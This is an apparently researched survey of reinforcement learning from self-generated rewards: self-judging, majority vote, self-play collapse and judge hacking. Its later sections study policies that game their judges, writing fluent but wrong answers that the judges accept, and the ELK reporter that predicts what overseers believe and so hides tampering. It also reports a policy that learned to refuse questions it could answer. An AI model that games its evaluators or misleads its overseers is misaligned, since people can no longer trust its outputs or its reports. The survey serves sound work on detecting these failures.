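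In many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one, which researchers call the *generation–verification gap*. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 19, one solution is $(7 \times 3) - 2$. Checking it takes two operations, but finding it requires searching through many possible expressions. There are 7,680 ways to order all four numbers, choose three operations and place the brackets, and there are more expressions that leave a number out.

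Whether this helps training depends on the judge's errors. Suppose that a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and that the judge accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the policy's answers to a question are right, and the judge accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong answers at rate $f$. The share of accepted answers that are right is $pt/(pt + (1-p)f)$, which exceeds $p$ exactly when $t$ is greater than $f$. With $p$ at 30%, $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 20%, about 66% of the accepted answers are right, so training on the verdicts favours correct answers. If the judge can't tell right from wrong, $t$ equals $f$ and the share stays at 30%. If the judge shares the misconception behind the wrong answers, $f$ may exceed $t$, and training then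 favours wrong answers. A judge can be accurate on average and still fail on such questions, which resemble the conflict cases in Lu's probing study.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, tests whether the gap explains a related puzzle. Training a reward model on human preferences and then optimising against it often works better than training the policy on the same preferences directly, even though the reward model can only lose information from the data. The paper proves that the two routes give the same policy under ideal conditions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring functions.

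In practice the two-stage route did better. When a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained directly to summarise posts, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. Continuing from that policy with the two-stage route raised the figure to 59.3%, with no extra human data. The paper's explanation is that a reward function is often simpler than the behaviour it rewards, so a network needs fewer examples to learn it. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones did.

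The advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as generating. When summaries were only two words long, the second stage raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward counted word overlap with a hidden reference summary, the second stage did not improve the score (0.354 before and 0.352 after). These experiments support the gap between checking and generating as a mechanism, but they don't show that a policy can supply the preferences itself, because the reward models learned from preference data. *Grad2Reward*, discussed below, cites Song and colleagues for the claim that language models are often better at discriminating between answers than at generating them.

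### Self-judging, majority vote and confidence

Unlike a self-judge, majority vote needs no grading prompt. The policy answers the same question many times, and every response with the most common final answer gets a reward of 1. *Test-time reinforcement learning*, or TTRL, does this on the test questions. A softer version rewards each response with the fraction of responses that give the same answer, so an answer given by 10 of 16 responses gets 0.625. Confidence rewards are higher when the policy's probabilities are more concentrated, for instance when entropy is low. The endogenous reward is closely related to confidence rewards.

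Majority vote and confidence depend only on how often or how firmly the policy gives an answer, so they can't favour a minority answer for being better supported. A self-judge runs a new computation on the content of the answer, so it can favour such an answer and could benefit from a generation–verification gap.

Consider a question to which the policy answers A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. In a large group, A is almost always the most common answer, so A earns 1 and the others earn 0. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies A's probability by 7.39 and renormalises:

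| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 83% |
| B | 35% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 7% |

Accuracy on this question roughly doubles if A is correct and drops from 35% to 10% if B is correct, but the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.83 in both cases. In groups of 16, B will sometimes be ahead by chance, but A leads more often and the average update favours A.

Suppose there are many such questions and the policy is well calibrated, so A is correct for 40% of them, B for 35% and C for 25%. Sampling gives an accuracy of $0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 34.5\%$, and always answering A gives 40%, so sharpening adds at most 5.5 points. If the policy systematically overrates A, so that A is correct for only 30% of the questions and B for 45%, sharpening lowers accuracy from 34% to 30%.

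Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse these dynamics for a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer to a single question. They use the agreement reward and add a term of strength $c$ that pulls the policy back towards giving all $n$ answers equally often. They prove that if $c$ is below $1/n$, almost every starting policy ends up favouring whichever answer was most common at the start. With three answers and $c$ at 0.2, the policy ends up giving that answer about 84% of the time and the other two 8% each. If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, which is 0.375 for three answers, every policy ends up giving all answers equally often and loses whatever it knew about the question. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

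No setting of $c$ corrects a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it can keep the right answer among the samples but can't rank it first. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL on the MATH-500 benchmark, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse if they added it before GRPO's normalisation. The bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct but lowered the accuracy of a single sample, so it is worth using if a better judge will later choose among the samples. Unlike the single-question model, a real policy shares its weights across questions, so what it learns from right majorities may correct some wrong ones.

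### Reported gains

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested a method also known as RLSR. Qwen2.5-7B was the policy, and a frozen copy of it was the judge. The judge saw only the question and the text inside the answer tags, so the policy could not influence the grade through its surrounding explanation. The researchers compared four grading prompts on Countdown. Under the three less explicit prompts, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its self-assigned reward diverged from the true reward. Under the most explicit prompt, self-judging improved on the baseline by about 20%, similar to the gain from a formal verifier.

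This is good evidence that a model can check Countdown answers well enough to learn from its own judgments, but weaker evidence that it can do so without outside help. Simonds and colleagues revised the judge's prompt several times to reduce false positives, using a formal verifier to see which prompts failed. The verifier therefore helped them select the judge, even though it was not part of the reward.

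On a simpler set of integrals, the judge wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of the time, and the policy still improved. By the formula above, if both error rates were 10%, about 91% of the answers the judge accepted at the policy's starting accuracy of 54% would be right. The false-positive rate then rose slowly during training. In a fuller test, the model wrote 9,000 practice integrals and judged its own solutions to them. It reached 43% on the MIT Integration Bee's qualifying exam, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement over the base model. The exam has 20 problems, so if they mean percentage points, the gain is fewer than two problems. The model's score then levelled off, and they suspect that the fixed judge was the cause.

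GPT-4o also judged a stronger policy, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. GPT-4o scored 42% on the exam and the policy scored 50%, yet after training on GPT-4o's verdicts the policy averaged 67%. A separate judge adds its own information, so the data-processing bound doesn't apply, but the result shows that a judge can help a policy that solves more problems than the judge does.

*Grad2Reward* extends self-judging to medical advice and science questions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, gave a frozen copy of the initial policy a list of criteria for each question and asked it whether the answer met each one. They then used the gradient of the judge's verdict to estimate how much each token had contributed to it, and divided the reward accordingly. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the final grader:

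| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 |
| Grad2Reward, self-judge | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 |
| Grad2Reward, 30-billion-parameter judge | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 |

The small self-judge did nearly as well as a judge twenty times its size. But the datasets supplied criteria specific to each question, so the judge only had to decide whether, say, an answer mentioned a particular risk. Those criteria are themselves outside information. The final grader also scored answers against criteria, so the gains are in meeting criteria of that kind. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with an answer key, a policy trained with Grad2Reward scored 26.1% and one trained with ordinary GRPO scored 24.7%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

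*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mixed self-judging with two kinds of verified task in a single GRPO run. For mathematics and code, a rule checked the answers. For preference data, the model ranked several responses and was rewarded for agreeing with the recorded ranking. This reward was the number of pairs it ordered correctly minus the number it ordered wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. For open-ended instructions, the model scored its own eight responses, and those scores became the rewards. The self-judged instructions were added only after 100 steps of training on the other two kinds of task.

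The untrained Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test graded by GPT-4o. Training it using GRPO with a separately trained reward model raised the score to 42.2, and training it on the mixture raised it to 44.8. On RewardBench, which tests judging ability, the model scored 85.2 after training on preference and reasoning data, and 62.4 after training on reasoning data and self-judged instructions without the preference data. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model needs human preferences to become a reliable judge. The model that scored 85.2 was trained without self-judged data, so their account of judge and policy improving each other remains mostly untested. The published results also don't include an AlpacaEval score for self-judging without preference data, which would have shown how a poor self-judge affects the policy.

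Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, made a more direct comparison of self-generated rewards. They trained Qwen3.5-9B without answer labels on four tasks: understanding people's intentions, sentiment, humour and personal preferences. Their own method, RLCE, uses a frozen copy of the policy to write tests that distinguish two candidate answers, and then checks the tests against the input. To decide whether "nice job" is praise or sarcasm, for example, a test might ask whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. Changes from the base model were:

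| Reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | +1.52 | +1.98 | −3.25 | −3.35 |
| Policy as judge | +2.08 | +2.49 | −2.67 | +2.01 |
| RLCE | +3.23 | +6.07 | +6.35 | +30.66 |

All three rewards come from the same starting weights, so information alone can't explain the differences between them. RLCE breaks a hard judgment into smaller checks that the model can make more reliably. It also considers each distinct answer once, however many samples gave it, so an answer gets no advantage from being common. The bound allowed a 30-point gain on PrefEval, but training with the simpler rewards didn't achieve it.

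### Gains that the label did not cause

A policy can improve under a reward that contains no information about which answers are right. Base models often lose marks for the form of their answers, and almost any reward that favours orderly responses will recover some of those marks. Simonds and colleagues had their models write integrals in the syntax of SymPy, a mathematics package, which Qwen initially did badly. Automatic scores could therefore rise through better syntax as well as better integration, so the researchers marked the final exam answers by hand.

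Gains may also come from memory. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues (2026) in which corrupted reward signals activated memorisation shortcuts in language models. If a benchmark's questions appeared in the pretraining text, a policy might score higher by recalling them, and the gain would be weak evidence of the labels' quality.

A comparison with the untrained model can't rule out either explanation. A better control is to repeat the run with the same labels shuffled among the responses to each question. This keeps the prompts, the number of updates and the share of accepted answers the same but removes the link between label and response. Only the gain over the shuffled run is evidence that the label was informative. The Countdown experiment has the opposite control, a run with true labels. It shows that the self-judge did about as well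 as a perfect one, but not how much of the improvement either set of labels caused.

Grad2Reward found little difference between small and large judges, but this result is similarly ambiguous. The small model may judge the criteria well, or all the judges may have rewarded some common feature, such as longer answers that cover more points. Shuffling the verdicts would not distinguish these explanations, because in both the labels depend on the responses. Having human experts grade the answers without the criteria could help.

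### Collapse in self-play and repeated rounds

In self-play, the policy also writes the questions. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both a proposer, which wrote a short Python program and an input, and a solver, which predicted what the program would print. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed. The solver's reward came from the true output in some runs and from the share of 16 answers that agreed in others. The proposer's measure of difficulty likewise used either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

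They varied one more thing, a gate that ran each proposed program twice and admitted it only if it ran successfully and printed the same result both times. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language of 15 operators in which every valid program has exactly one integer output. Final accuracy in the seven configurations was:

| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
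|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language. With the gate on, a solver trained without any true outputs reached 0.67, close to the 0.71 of a solver that always received them. Some of the rise from 0.14 may be the base model learning the answer format, but the small gap between the two solvers suggests that, on well-defined programs, the most common answer was usually good enough to learn from.

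Without the gate, training on the agreement reward made the solver's Python answers agree almost perfectly within about 200 steps, but almost all of them were wrong. At that point every response in a group earns the same reward, so the advantages are zero and nothing in the loop can correct the error. Ambiguous programs speed this up. If a program prints a set in an order that changes from run to run, no answer is reliably right, but the solver can still settle on one and earn the full reward. Pu and colleagues found that such tasks earned more reward than clean ones once the solver had settled, so the reward drew training towards the worst data.

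A reward based on true outputs didn't prevent the ungated Python runs from collapsing either, because on ambiguous programs the recorded output is partly chance. In the artificial language, which has no ambiguous programs, the same reward kept accuracy near its starting level. Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters more than the choice of reward. That conclusion needs qualifying, because in the artificial language the reward alone determined whether an ungated run collapsed.

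They also report that the ungated agreement solver collapsed faster in Python when the proposer had access to true outputs. They attribute this to cleaner tasks, which made consensus easier to reach. In the artificial language, however, the run with that proposer ended higher (0.38 against 0.18), so the effect may not be general.

A leaky gate can do damage that accuracy on held-out programs barely shows. When the gate admitted 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true training accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate admitted 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average over several tests remained slightly above its starting level. Pu and colleagues compare this with a proof by Rad and colleagues (2026) that training on a fixed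 set of tasks with a noisy verifier goes wrong when $t - f$ falls below zero. If the gate is treated as the verifier, $t - f$ was still 0.6 when accuracy collapsed. Unlike training on a fixed set of tasks, self-play lets bad tasks influence what the proposer writes next, so errors build up.

Collapse can also follow real improvement. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a self-play system called R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, using majority answers as labels. Accuracy on MATH, measured against an answer key, peaked at round 4 and was declining from round 9. Systems like R-Zero keep questions on which roughly half the samples agree, because these are neither too easy nor too hard. But the majority answer to these questions is only moderately trustworthy. If the solver were well calibrated, about half the labels would be wrong.

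To detect the turning point without an answer key, the researchers fitted a small language model to each round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. This measure of novelty reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. It is useful for detecting when the loop has begun to repeat itself, but it doesn't measure correctness, so new mistakes would also score well.

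Pu and colleagues cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) by Shafayat and colleagues as reporting similar instability in self-rewarding systems. Hwang and Hwang cite the same paper when explaining that late repairs fail because even a good verifier cannot select the right answer once it has disappeared from the samples.

### Conditions for a gain

Majority vote first requires that the most common answer be right more often than an average sample. Before training, a developer can check this on a few hundred questions with known answers. If single samples are right 50% of the time and the most common answer 58%, sharpening can add about eight points on those questions, and some of the gain may carry over to others. If the most common answer is right less often than single samples, training will probably do harm. Confidence rewards similarly require that the policy's most confident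 answers be right more often than the rest. According to Pu and colleagues, He and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that such rewards succeed when a model's prior confidence matches correctness and fail when it doesn't.

A self-judge has to accept right answers more often than wrong answers to the same question, because differences in difficulty between questions can make a judge look more accurate than it is, as they can with a probe. The developer also has to repeat this measurement during training. The three failed Countdown prompts seemed to work until the policy found the wrong answers that they accepted.

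Most of the lasting gains also relied on outside information that never appeared in the reward as a correct answer. A formal verifier guided the choice of Countdown prompt, the Grad2Reward datasets came with criteria, and URPO's judge learned from human preferences. The loop that used the least outside information was the gated Python run in which the solver was rewarded for agreement and the proposer relied on its own claimed outputs. The interpreter checked only whether a program ran and gave a stable result, which was enough to exclude the tasks on which agreement meant nothing. It is harder to say what the gate would check in tasks that have no equivalent of an interpreter, such as much open-ended writing.

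Sharpening helps only for a limited time, because each round makes the policy's most common answers more common. This leaves less disagreement to learn from and fewer minority answers that a later correction could use. A developer can stop training when accuracy peaks by testing the policy on a small set of held-out questions with known answers. These should come from the same kind of task as the training questions, because at a 40% leak in the Python experiment, the broader average still looked good when accuracy on the trained task was close to zero.

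## How a policy learns to satisfy a judge without being right

Held-out questions with known answers show when training has stopped making a policy more accurate, but not what the policy is learning instead. A 2021 report describes one possibility, that a model learns what its evaluator will believe.

### Predicting what the evaluator will believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like best. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in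 its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train an added component, the reporter, to report whether the diamond is still there. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty more generally in its announcement as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on scenes that people can label with confidence and hope it stays honest on harder ones. This could produce a "direct translator", which restates the predictor's internal state in human terms. It could equally produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Both give the same answers on easy scenes, so they get the same training loss. After a theft that no human could detect, the simulator would still report that the diamond is safe, while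 the translator would report the theft.

When people make labelling mistakes, the simulator matches the labels better than the translator does. If people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong, a perfect translator disagrees with 20 labels and a perfect simulator with none. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave such mistakes aside because the problem arises without them. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so they don't estimate how likely the failure is. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

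Reinforcement learning against a judge adds pressure that the reporter doesn't face, because the reporter learns from a fixed set of labels, while a policy keeps writing new answers and earns reward for each one the judge accepts. Being right earns as much reward as predicting the verdict when the judge is correct, but only predicting the verdict earns reward when the judge is wrong.

### The judge–truth gap

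As before, $p$ is the policy's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ are the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, so $f$ is the false-positive rate. The judge's overall acceptance rate is $pt + (1-p)f$. Subtracting the true accuracy gives the judge–truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)f - p(1-t)$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Zhou measured these quantities for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judged its own answers to school maths problems. Before training, $p$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $t$ was about 0.964. The judge therefore accepted

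$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.716$$

of the answers, which leaves a gap of about 0.51. Only 28% of the accepted answers were right.

The gap can't exceed $1-p$, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, and it reaches that limit when the judge accepts everything. Zhou presents the limit as a falsifiable bound, but no experiment could exceed it. How close training brings a policy to the limit is an open question.

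An inaccurate judge can still have a small gap. If half the answers are right and the judge misjudges 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the two terms cancel and the gap is zero. Zhou therefore also tracks $f$ and the difference $t-f$, called discrimination.

### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou's preprint, from July 2026, uses GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, judged them without a reference answer, and was trained with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy to about 20%, by switching off the model's extended reasoning and asking for only a final answer and a short trace, so that the judge would have plenty of wrong answers to accept. With a full chain of reasoning, Qwen3 policies got 76–88% of such problems right.

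Zhou audited the model on questions it had not trained on, comparing each final answer with the dataset's own solution. Those solutions were kept out of all prompts and training signals. On all 1,319 test questions, averaged over three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers), the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The gap between acceptance and accuracy reached 0.735, against a ceiling of 0.79. Over three further rounds, audited on 128 questions, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy was roughly flat.

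Because the policy and the judge were the same model, training might only have made the judge more lenient. Zhou checked this by grading with a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen judge's false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 at 8 billion and from 0.60 to 0.89 at 14 billion, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers that were accepted were shorter on average than before, with a clean layout and incorrect arithmetic.

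A control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the reference answer. The gap changed by less than 0.01, whereas acceptance rose by 0.14 in the matching run that used the judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation. It is less clear that this reward also kept accuracy flat, because even correct labels raised accuracy by only 0.03.

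| Setting | Accuracy before | Ceiling | Gap after | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, short answers | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B, short answers (128 questions) | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B, full reasoning, GSM-Plus (one seed) | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

The gap in the third row is small mainly because the policy made few mistakes. The judge still accepted 54% of them. If the policy later moved to harder questions, it would make more mistakes, and the gap would be much larger with the same judge.

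The effect doesn't require training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then selected programs that the same model accepted as judge. The gap for the selected program grew from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.59 with 16, while the share that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs, the gap depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, from −0.11 under a strict prompt to +0.72 under a lenient one.

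Zhou repeated the self-play runs with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge. In three of five seeds, acceptance rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to 0.75–0.82. The other two seeds showed no inflation, so a developer who ran only one of them would have concluded that the setup was safe. In the inflated runs, the outputs also grew longer, and the length limit cut off 40–44% of them, compared with 14% before. Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter, so a rule against long answers would have helped with Gemma but not with Qwen.

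### Other judges and panels of judges

If a policy had found only the quirks of its own judge, a different judge should catch the errors. Zhou had several other models grade the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after training. These figures come from the seed with the mildest inflation:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
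| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all agree | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

The errors carried over to every judge to different degrees. Llama's false-positive rate rose by only nine points. Its discrimination fell from 0.27 to 0.08, and slightly more than half of that drop came from rejecting correct answers it would have accepted before.

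Requiring all three judges to agree barely improved on Llama alone, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look polished and half look clumsy, and each judge accepts 80% of the polished ones and 20% of the clumsy ones. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. Instead, all three accept 51% of the polished ones and about 1% of the clumsy ones, or 26% overall. If training then makes every wrong answer look polished, all three judges accept 51% of the wrong answers.

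Zhou proves a general version for voting rules under which an extra vote to accept never hurts an answer. If every judge becomes more likely to accept as some shared signal of plausibility rises, no such rule can reliably reject wrong answers that all the judges find highly plausible. The proof depends on that shared signal, so it would not cover a judge whose verdict rested on something else, such as an answer it had committed to before using the candidate's.

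Using the panel as the training reward didn't help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge that had no part in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before and 85% after. Errors had to get past three judges at once during training, which probably made them more likely to get past a fourth. Using a single judge from another family worked somewhat better, but training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge still left a gap of 0.40.

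### What carries over to new questions

A policy could also raise its reward by memorising which wrong answers the judge accepts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested how much of a judge's error carries over to questions outside the training set. The preprint covers 814 runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as policies. Each policy either answered a short factual question from memory or said "I don't know", and received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for abstaining.

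Mistakes about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The errors in Zhou's study carried over easily, and the form of the answers may explain the difference. A policy can reuse the layout and tone of a worked solution for any problem, but a one-word answer has almost no form to reuse. Yue and Vance found that form does carry over. When the grader favoured long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

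A policy can also learn to abstain on a whole category of questions when the judge rejects correct answers to some of them. With a lenient threshold, the judge accepted many wrong answers and the policy never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance also tried stricter ones. At the strictest, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Llama's training set included twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the judge rejected eleven of them. After training, Llama abstained on 98% of the 187 such capitals that it had previously known, though none of those questions appeared in training. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it had learned to abstain on questions it could still answer.

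To confirm the cause, they copied a judge's verdicts at a looser threshold and changed only the twelve. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. A majority vote of five judges at the strict threshold rejected ten or eleven of the twelve and produced the same loss. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the abstention rate, because the policy abstained less on other kinds of question. The judge–truth gap is also an average over questions, so it could hide such a loss too.

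### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Zhou's judges were mostly the policy itself or models of similar size. A stronger judge might take longer to hack, either because it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones or because it is further ahead of the policy. Wang tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, an October 2026 preprint. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

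Wang first fine-tuned the policies, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K solutions. Wang then trained them with GRPO, using rewards from eight frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in twelve policy-judge pairings. Each judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, with no reference answer to compare it to, and the reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

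Wang measured a judge's skill before training by how well its scores ranked right answers above wrong ones (the AUC, or AUROC, used earlier for probes). The depth of hacking is the share of the judge's remaining resistance that the policy wears down:

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

Here $f_0$ is the false-positive rate before training and $f$ the rate between steps 101 and 150. If a judge goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60%, $h$ is 0.5. The results for the smaller policy were:

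| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted | Depth $h$ | Policy accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
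| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |

The first row also shows a limit of Zhou's ceiling. Zhou calculates it from accuracy before training, which is reasonable if accuracy doesn't change. Here the ceiling would have been 0.67, but by step 150 the judge accepted nearly every held-out answer and 2% of them were right, so the gap was 0.98.

When the policy gave its most probable answer to held-out questions, none of the twelve pairings gained more than 0.04 in accuracy at any point, averaged over seeds. Accuracy on the training samples rose in eleven of the twelve, which a developer might have taken for learning. In the four pairings that Wang checked, the rise was mostly sharpening.

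Wang then ran the same recipe with correct labels. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so its flat accuracy under the judges was due to their reward. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022, too little to distinguish from zero, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had nothing to do with them. The weak judges' reward probably did cause its decline, because its accuracy was still 0.32 after 150 steps with correct labels.

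The policies learned to write fluent but wrong solutions that a judge would accept. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Most of the errors that Wang read were fluent solutions with an arithmetic slip or a wrong setup.

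Across the twelve pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Hacking tended to be shallower when the judge was better at telling right from wrong. The rival explanation is that hacking depends on the gap in capability between the judge and the policy. It comes from Kenton and colleagues (2026), whom Wang cites as finding that hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy, and from a model of oversight by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which success depends on that gap.

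Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance go against this view. One compares a 0.5-billion-parameter policy paired with a 3-billion judge to a 1.5-billion policy paired with a 7-billion judge. The judge's lead over the policy is larger in the first pairing, both by parameter count and by Wang's measure of skill. If that lead were decisive, hacking should have come no sooner in the first pairing, but it came 3.5 times sooner, measured by when it reached a depth of 0.5. In the other comparison, hacking also came sooner in the pairing with the larger lead, by a factor of about 1.9.

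Twelve pairings still can't settle the matter. Wang defines the judge's lead as

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy})$$

where the logit of $q$ is $\log(q/(1-q))$. With only two policies, the second term takes only two values. Within the table above it is constant, so ranking the judges by skill and ranking them by lead give the same order. Only comparisons between the two policies can separate the explanations. The lead's correlation with depth was −0.30, weaker than −0.69, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Even that interval is optimistic, because the pairings share judges and policies and so aren't independent.

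The study also has no clean case of a judge weaker than its policy, where the rival explanation applies most directly. The closest is a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with the 1.5-billion policy, but the two solve GSM8K about equally well. Hacking reached a depth of 0.98 with this judge, but the comparison judge's 0.97 left almost no room to see a worse result. Wang also cites Kenton and colleagues as finding that weakening a frozen judge speeds up hacking. This finding fits both explanations, because weakening the judge lowers both its skill and its lead over the policy. A decisive experiment would hold the judge fixed and vary the policy over a wide range.

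AUC is also an incomplete measure of how well a judge will work as a reward. Llama-3.2 3B and the small Qwen3 judge had nearly the same AUC with the larger policy (0.70), but the depths were 0.80 and 0.98. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on medical and science questions, compares true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards for policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, they did so in 7 of 8, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts. Ratings produce fewer ties within a group of answers, so GRPO can learn from more groups. But most of the differences were small, and a larger language model graded the final answers, so some of the gain could be hacking.

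### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges gave a verdict without any reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. The tasks were general user requests with no answer key. The "gold standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. They also used it to evaluate the finished policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

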